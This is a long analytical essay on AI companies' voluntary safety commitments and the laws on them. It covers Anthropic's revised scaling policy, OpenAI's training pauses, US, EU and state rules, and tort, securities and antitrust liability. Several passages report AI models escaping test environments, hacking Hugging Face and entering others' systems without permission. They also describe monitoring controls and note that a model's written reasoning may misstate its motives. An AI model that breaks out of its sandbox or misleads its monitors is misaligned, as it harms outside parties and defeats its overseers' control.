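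A company can also rewrite its own framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the staff member in charge of the policy propose changes, and no one outside the company and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto them. The board approves the changes after consulting the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

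Some of Anthropic's earlier revisions loosened rules it had found hard to keep. In its published version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. The next version allowed six months, because the shorter interval had produced rushed tests. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop, and about a week later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Both changes had defensible reasons, and outsiders know about them only because Anthropic published them, but in each case the company decided for itself that its rule had been too strict.

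### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how far the 16 signatories had kept their promises to the White House. They used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only if they found enough evidence. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

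OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3 per cent. The average was 53.3 per cent. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association for frontier safety. They averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 for the other ten. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But the companies that joined were also those that built the most capable models and already had safety teams.

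Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 per cent, which cannot be right. No company met all three indicators, so even if the other five had each met two, the average would be only 20.8.) The next lowest average was 34.4 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The highest average, 92.2 per cent for marking AI-generated sound and pictures, is high partly because companies that made no such models got full marks.

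These scores are better evidence about disclosure than about conduct. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. This matters most for security, since companies have good reason not to describe their defences. But the scoring was lenient about conduct. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its services prevents the detection of abuse material. The study also has no baseline, so it cannot show whether the promises changed what any company did. The study recommends that future commitments be precise, fit each company's place in the industry and require evidence that the public can check.

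### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

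Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

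The policy itself adds a more general argument:

1. The risk to society depends on what all frontier developers do, not on one company's models.
2. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to influence the others.
4. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe.

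The second step is plausible only if rivals would advance about as fast without the company that paused. Anthropic is one of the leaders, and others copy its methods, so a pause by Anthropic might slow the field somewhat. The third step coincides with the company's commercial interest, which gives outsiders reason to want more than the company's word, though it does not refute the step. The policy also acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

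Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's blunter explanation to TIME, that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Critics replied that the promise was meant for exactly that situation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recorded that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not. Anthropic's best answer is that it had always called the policy a living document and had hoped governments would step in by the time the hardest requirements applied. That makes the change less of a breach, but it also means the original promise was weaker than many readers had assumed.

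Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if its own protections are weaker than those of competitors with such a model and it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise covers a close race with one careless competitor, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

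In exchange, the new policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. A third party must check about once a year whether the company followed its procedures. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of these goals in October 2026, about three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

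Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. One revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers, and another stated more clearly that the company could pause whenever it chose. A company that writes its own code can change the rules without leaving, whereas Lorillard had to resign publicly from the cigarette code in 1966 to escape its rules on health claims.

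### Pauses that no outsider required

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework had allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI did not use this as a reason to continue. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the stoppages to the early evidence about Astra and to an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during an evaluation.

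OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and a significant number of jobs stayed on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Under the new rules described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Some of this monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning is not always an accurate account of why the model acts as it does.

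The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the resulting rules on 18 November. Under these rules, frontier training has no live internet access, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a model must pass a review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases, like those in aviation, an aspiration.

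These rules are much more specific than anything in the 2023 commitments, and someone with access could check a halt within 35 seconds as easily as the NAB's limits on advertising time. But OpenAI wrote the rules, applies them and can drop them. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August because much of the text dated from 2023, when the dangers were mostly theoretical.

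Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had made OpenAI stop. On 30 November it announced a six-week delay of its next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described this as a delay of the release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that it applied to training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security did not satisfy him by January.

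Anthropic held a model back nine months after dropping its promise to do so, which is some evidence, though limited, that the promise mattered less than its critics feared. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news and that it was facing growing criticism from people who work on AI safety. A short delay that pleases investors is a poor guide to what a company would do if a long delay meant losing its lead.

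### Washington returns to voluntary rules

In October 2023 President Biden followed that year's commitments with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, then signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the new order told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which companies give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump put off signing that draft after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

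The companies and the government agreed on this framework in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework is voluntary and that smaller developers resented the government's decision to keep the text private. The White House commitments of 2023 were public, though hard to verify.

By then the industry was disclosing a series of accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI reported similar incidents. On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control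 that the signatories should establish:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and in use, including unintended hacking;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

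The outside auditor is an improvement on 2023, when no one had the job of checking. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". On the same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking incidents. A board committee that sees every report might have made the warnings harder to dismiss, if the reports had included them.

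### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act describes these duties briefly and leaves the detail to a code of practice.

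Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its structure is similar to that of the companies' frameworks. A signatory writes a safety framework, sets levels of acceptable risk for at least four dangers (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation), tests the model against them and does not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. It must send the framework, and a report on each model, to the Commission's AI Office. The American commitments never required this.

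More than two dozen companies signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that does not sign has the same duties but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, much as under the DSA's codes.

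Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both signed the code, over the agents that had escaped from test environments, and that it might do so that month.

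These cases may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which some lawyers argue covers the escapes. The companies could also point out that they disclosed the incidents themselves. The Commission could answer that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that a test is no longer a laboratory exercise once the model breaks into someone else's server. The code also asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with the law, its processes cover models that it has deployed externally and only "in some cases internally". If the exemption holds, the Act will be weakest before release, when the accidents of 2026 happened.

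### California and New York

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 1047, would have required yearly audits and let the attorney general sue developers whose models caused serious harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which relies mainly on disclosure. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to TensorFeed.

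Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It must follow the framework and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new text and the reasons for the change. It must report on each new model before releasing it. The law also protects employees who report dangers and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

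New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the legislature's leaders agreed to bring it close to California's law.

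| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model covered | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
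| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking new funding in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A $1 million fine would matter mainly for the publicity and for what the case revealed.

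California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow as well. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophes, and models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a higher risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident might not fit any of these categories, so the law may not have required the developers to report the 2026 incidents they chose to disclose.

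### Attempts to override the states

Developers have complained that a different law in each state would be costly to follow, and many Republicans in Congress agree. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

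An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework. The case for a single national rule is reasonable, since a model is the same product in New York and California. It is much weaker if the national rule is voluntary, because overriding the states would then leave American developers with no enforceable duty of this kind at home.

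### First draft or delay

Supporters of voluntary frameworks argue that legislators needed them as a first draft. Anthropic and GovAI both credit the frameworks with shaping SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the texts support the claim, since all three require a document of the kind Anthropic first published in 2023. The frameworks also weakened the objection that such rules were impractical, much as landlords' custom did in the New York shower-door case.

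The American laws that adopted the companies' frameworks kept their main weakness, which is that each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented the change. Companies have also begun to keep two sets of rules. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its new governance framework covers emerging legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. States can most easily enforce the documents written to comply with their laws, so the more ambitious promises remain voluntary. Google did something similar in Europe when it gave up its fact-checking commitments before the disinformation code gained legal weight.

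The opposite argument is that promises let governments put off legislation. The clearest attempt to do this came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for general-purpose models in place of binding rules in the AI Act. The European Parliament refused, and the Act included both codes and binding rules. Biden's order followed the first promises so quickly that they can hardly have delayed it. The argument is stronger for 2026, when the government responded to break-ins with the accord, which leaves legislation for a later date. But Trump's opposition to regulation would probably have delayed legislation even without the accord.

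Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act together. It admitted in February that this had mostly not happened. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, instead asked for legislation on risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and the pace of development. It also listed steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily towards the same rules.

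## How existing law treats AI companies' safety promises

A company can usually drop a voluntary safety promise at any time, but it may be sued if it breaks one. Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework promising to test each new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing the model. It skips the test for one model to launch ahead of a rival. Three months later, a criminal uses that model to write a worm that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

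California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from one that does not. The patient's family cannot sue under that law. They would have to rely on much older kinds of law, which American courts have barely begun to apply to frontier models.

### Negligence towards strangers

Negligence is the family's most obvious claim. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that the duty to take reasonable care does not come from a contract. A developer owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including a patient who has never used a chatbot. The duty mainly covers bodily injury and property damage. A supplier that merely lost a week's orders from the hospital would probably have no claim, because courts allow negligence suits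 over purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances.

A developer sued over a crime committed with its AI model will blame the criminal. Courts often accept this defence if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime, but AI companies have warned about misuse for years. If a company's safety framework gives cyberattacks as the reason for a test, that is good evidence that the company foresaw them. Foreseeability may not be enough to make the company liable, however. Some courts have shielded gun makers from suits over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could differ over AI as they have over guns.

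### The framework as evidence

The family must next show that the developer was careless. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) is the fullest recent survey of how courts use standards in such cases. It covers 107 reported cases, and its "standards" include official rules, engineering codes, industry custom and companies' internal policies. The cases came from keyword searches, and ChatGPT wrote a first draft of the analysis, which Hurwitz revised, so the categories are more reliable than the account of any single case. The main finding is that courts rarely let a standard decide a case, and that how much a standard counts depends largely on what a party wants to prove with it.

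| What a standard can help to prove | Use in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Duty | By publishing the promise, the developer took on a duty to test |
| Breach | The developer took less care than it had itself thought necessary |
| Feasibility | Rivals ran a similar test, so this developer could have done so too |
| Knowledge | The developer knew of the danger before release |
| Causation and shared fault | The hospital had ignored ordinary security guidance |
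| Misrepresentation | The developer told customers that it tested every model |
| Damages | The developer skipped the test knowingly, which may justify punitive damages |

The family's weakest argument is that the framework created a duty to the patient. Courts usually ask whether someone relied on a voluntary promise or whether the promise increased the risk, and the patient had probably never heard of the framework. The family does not need this argument, because the ordinary duty of care already covers the patient.

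The framework is more useful as evidence of breach. Courts generally treat a company's own rules as relevant but not decisive, and some are wary of giving them much weight. In 2002 Indiana's highest court ordered a new trial for a woman who had slipped in a Walmart, because the judge had told the jury that the store's manual showed what Walmart recognised as ordinary care. The court reasoned that a company may set rules stricter than the law requires, and that the law should not discourage this. An AI developer would make the same argument.

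Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. If a family sues a developer over a safety test it promised but did not run, and most frontier developers run that test, the family can argue that the developer fell below common practice as well as its own promise. If no other developer runs it, the developer can cite custom in its defence, though *The T.J. Hooper* allows a jury to find the whole industry careless.

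The date of a test or standard also matters, especially in a field that changes within months. A test that became common after a model's release can show that testing was possible, but it is poor evidence of what developers knew before then. In a Mississippi case that Hurwitz and Lu cite, an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974.

Developers want juries to see some of this evidence. In its answer to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing and cited a published scorecard. Relying on test results in this way makes it hard for a company to object to questions about a test it skipped.

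### Would the test have prevented the death?

Causation is probably the family's largest obstacle. Proving that the model contributed to the attack is not enough. The family has to prove that the *omission of the test* did, which takes several steps:

1. The criminal used this developer's model.
2. The test would have revealed that the model could write such a worm.
3. The developer would then have withheld the model or added safeguards that worked.
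4. The criminal could not have done the same thing with another company's model.

The victims of a cyberattack may never learn that AI was involved. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, its logs may identify the user, but there are no such logs if it has published the weights. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier kind of release.

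Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that it may be difficult to prove that a missing test caused an injury, because nobody can trace what happens inside a model. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, replies that judges have often relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors at a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could show that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, had made her ill. The appeal court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

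This reasoning would help the family with the second and third steps, since the test was meant to prevent cyberattacks. It would help much less with the first and fourth, which concern the criminal's choice of tools.

The family's case would be easier if the model had broken into the hospital's systems by itself while working for an innocent user. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts treat such behaviour as a malfunction and let the jury infer carelessness from the behaviour alone. The family would then need fewer expert witnesses, who are scarce in this field. Many outside experts on frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, and independent testers depend on those companies for access.

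The family could also sue under product liability law, which in some states does not require proof of carelessness. But courts have not settled whether a model is a product, and Ramakrishnan notes that this law would not cover a stolen model or one that escaped from a company's internal tests. The choice of claim could also affect which evidence a court allows. In 2023 Pennsylvania's highest court confirmed that a manufacturer cannot defend an allegedly defective design by showing that it met industry standards, because a maker can be liable for a dangerous product even if it behaved well.

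### Deception and contract

A broken safety promise may also count as deception. For two decades the FTC has brought similar cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook accepted an FTC order after one such case in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

The developer's exact words would matter in a deception case. "We test every model before release" became false when the untested model came out, but "We aim to test every model" may not have. A company that rewrites its framework before the release may avoid the charge. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier to show for a bank that bought the model to use on its own systems than for a student who wanted help with essays. Any penalty would go to the government, so the family would gain only whatever evidence the case made public.

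The family has no contract claim, because neither they nor the patient had a contract with the developer. Customers do have one, but software companies usually sell their products "as is" and disclaim nearly all liability in the terms of use, as Hyperdimensional, the newsletter of the AI policy writer Dean Ball, explains. A large customer could insist on writing the framework into its contract, but most users cannot negotiate their terms.

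### *Musk v. OpenAI* and charitable duties

Some developers have also made promises about their purpose. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Co-founder Elon Musk donated $38 million. He later sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, alleging that they had turned the charity into a business worth $800 billion, as the Daily Journal reported. If a court had accepted this argument, founding missions might have become enforceable.

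The jury did not reach the question because it found on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also did not reach the claim that Microsoft had helped in the alleged breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. Musk said he would appeal.

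The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a non-profit's duties. Few people could have brought the case. Musk had been a donor and could pay for a long trial, but he also owned a competitor, which gave jurors a reason to doubt his motives. A patient's family, for example, would not have donated to the charity or had any other connection to it.

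State attorneys general usually enforce charitable duties, and they have had more effect on OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change in return for conditions. One is that the new company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. If the developer in the example had accepted such a condition, an attorney general could ask why it put a launch date ahead of a safety test. OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce that duty.

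### Companies that sell shares

Securities law lets investors sue a company that deceives them about something that affects the value of its shares. They generally have to prove that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. False statements about safety can be grounds for a suit. Shareholders of Massey Energy, whose mine in West Virginia exploded in 2010 and killed 29 people, obtained $265 million after arguing that the company had misrepresented its safety record. Regulators can also act. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, fined Boeing $200 million for assuring investors that the 737 MAX was safe when it knew of a continuing problem with the flight-control software.

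If the developer's shares fell when the public learned about the skipped test, its investors would have a similar case. Their main difficulty would again be the wording of the company's statements. Judges dismiss claims over general boasts, such as a statement that safety comes first, and a statute protects many predictions that carry suitable warnings. That protection does not apply when a company first offers its shares to the public. Buyers in such an offering can also sue the company over a false statement in the offering's filing without proving intent to deceive. OpenAI was preparing for a listing when the Musk trial ended, so its lawyers had good reason to check everything it said about safety.

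This route could produce a very large bill, and it would compensate only the shareholders. The patient's family would be paid nothing from it.

### Harms too large to compensate

No company could pay for the worst harms that developers warn about, so the threat of lawsuits cannot deter companies in proportion to the size of those harms. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and it chooses among three levels of safety spending. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

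| Safety measures | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The developer can lose at most its $5 billion, so its expected loss is only a fortieth of the public's. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, the developer's cheapest option is the basic measures, which cost it $60 million including its expected loss, but the comprehensive measures are easily the best for the public.

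Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful developer can escape liability. On his own figures, this is only partly true. If courts accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, a developer that adopts them spends $50 million and has no further liability, so it will prefer them to the basic ones. If courts require the comprehensive measures, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million, and a company that looked only at expected cost would not do it.

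Weil wants stricter rules. In his view, negligence depends on whether a company took the right precautions, so negligence law cannot deal with dangerous behaviour that no known precaution would have prevented. He also proposes punitive damages when a small accident shows that a company risked a much larger one. The hospital case might qualify, since a model that can shut down one hospital might shut down hundreds. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. Setting the amount would be difficult, because a jury would have to estimate the damage from a catastrophe that did not happen.

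Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find it careless to release a model at all. He also thinks strict liability would discourage companies from offering models that mostly benefit other people. Both writers accept that ordinary lawsuits give developers too little reason to guard against a catastrophe. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts also sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair or harmful to society.

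Ramakrishnan also wants regulation before any harm occurs because companies have an incentive not to look for dangers. Looking creates documents that a plaintiff can use to prove that the company knew of the dangers. Makers of other risky products have the same incentive, but regulators often require them to test. Governments and the public also depend unusually heavily on frontier developers to discover what their models can do. He concludes that independent people, whether officials or private experts, need legal power to check the companies' work. In 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that such regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because dangerous abilities have since begun to appear.

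### The incentive to promise less

In the hospital case, the skipped test would be much harder to use against the developer if the developer had never promised to run it. Lawyers will therefore advise companies to publish vague goals, or to keep their strictest rules out of any document a court might read as a commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI already separate their legal compliance documents from their more ambitious policies.

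Under American evidence law, if a company makes a product safer after an injury, the victim generally cannot use the change to prove that the company had been negligent, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. No comparable rule protects a company that promised more than the law required, although the Indiana ruling on Walmart's manual offers some protection.

Legislators could also penalise poor safety practices that break no promise. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages if a developer that loses a lawsuit had failed to investigate the danger or had not hired independent evaluators. He also suggests that directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used. In the example, failing to run a test that a rival ran would then count against the developer, even if it had never promised to run one. He doubts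 that such changes would be enough on their own.

### Juries, hindsight and safe harbours

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, thinks the familiar objections to courts, that they act late and rely on people without technical training, are especially serious for AI. A juror might have to judge, ten years later, which tests a company should have chosen in a very young field, and by then developers would learn little from the verdict about what to do next. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND panel made similar complaints, but also praised courts for their flexibility and doubted that Congress would act quickly.

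The hindsight complaint is weaker in the hospital case, because the jury would be comparing the developer's conduct with the plan the developer had before the release. Juries also decide difficult questions about drugs and aircraft, with help from experts whose methods a judge has reviewed. The risk of inconsistent verdicts is more serious, since fifty states could reach different conclusions about the same model.

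Ball warned in his newsletter in 2025 that developers could not expect software's traditional freedom from liability to last. He discussed two compromises. A developer could accept a central regulator in return for full or partial protection from lawsuits, or it could earn protection by following best practices written by the industry or a standards body. Ball was more drawn to a system of contracts, in which AI agents would negotiate how a developer and its customer share each risk. This would suit a customer such as a florist better than a hospital patient, who has no part in the negotiation. Ball proposed that the contracts provide for injured outsiders, and acknowledged that the system would not suit catastrophes.

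Fathom favours independent verification organisations. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, showed how they might work. The state would have approved private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injuries. The bill stalled that year.

Much would depend on how strong the protection was. Hurwitz and Lu describe several versions from other industries. Texas law presumes that a product is not defective if it meets federal safety standards, but a victim can still win by showing that the standards were inadequate. Michigan protected makers of federally approved drugs almost completely until it repealed its law in 2023.

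The hospital family could argue under the weaker version that the certifier should have noticed the missing test, but under the stronger version they might recover nothing, even if the certifier had been careless. Because developers would pay the certifiers, the certifiers would have the same reason to be lenient as the children's privacy programmes. If a company lost the safe harbour as soon as it skipped a promised test, it would at least have a reason to keep the promise.

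A safe harbour does not cover the costs of a catastrophe. Ball suggests looking at nuclear power, where American operators share a large insurance pool and the law limits their total liability. Insurers would need some estimate of the risk before they could offer anything similar for AI, but Ball notes that no good estimates exist.

### Agreements to slow down together

Suppose that after the hospital attack, the developer and three rivals agree not to release any model until it has passed the skipped test. This seems like the best answer to competitive pressure, since no company would lose its lead by being careful, but antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back products.

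The issue became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). In July, senior staff at several companies had signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government support.

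Six days after the essay, four paying subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains how they built the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, almost entirely from public statements:

1. Amodei's essay was the offer, and the other executives' replies were the acceptance.
2. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, so the companies knew the risk.
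3. Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation.
4. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The subscribers say the slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they are seeking three times their losses. They do not object to each company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

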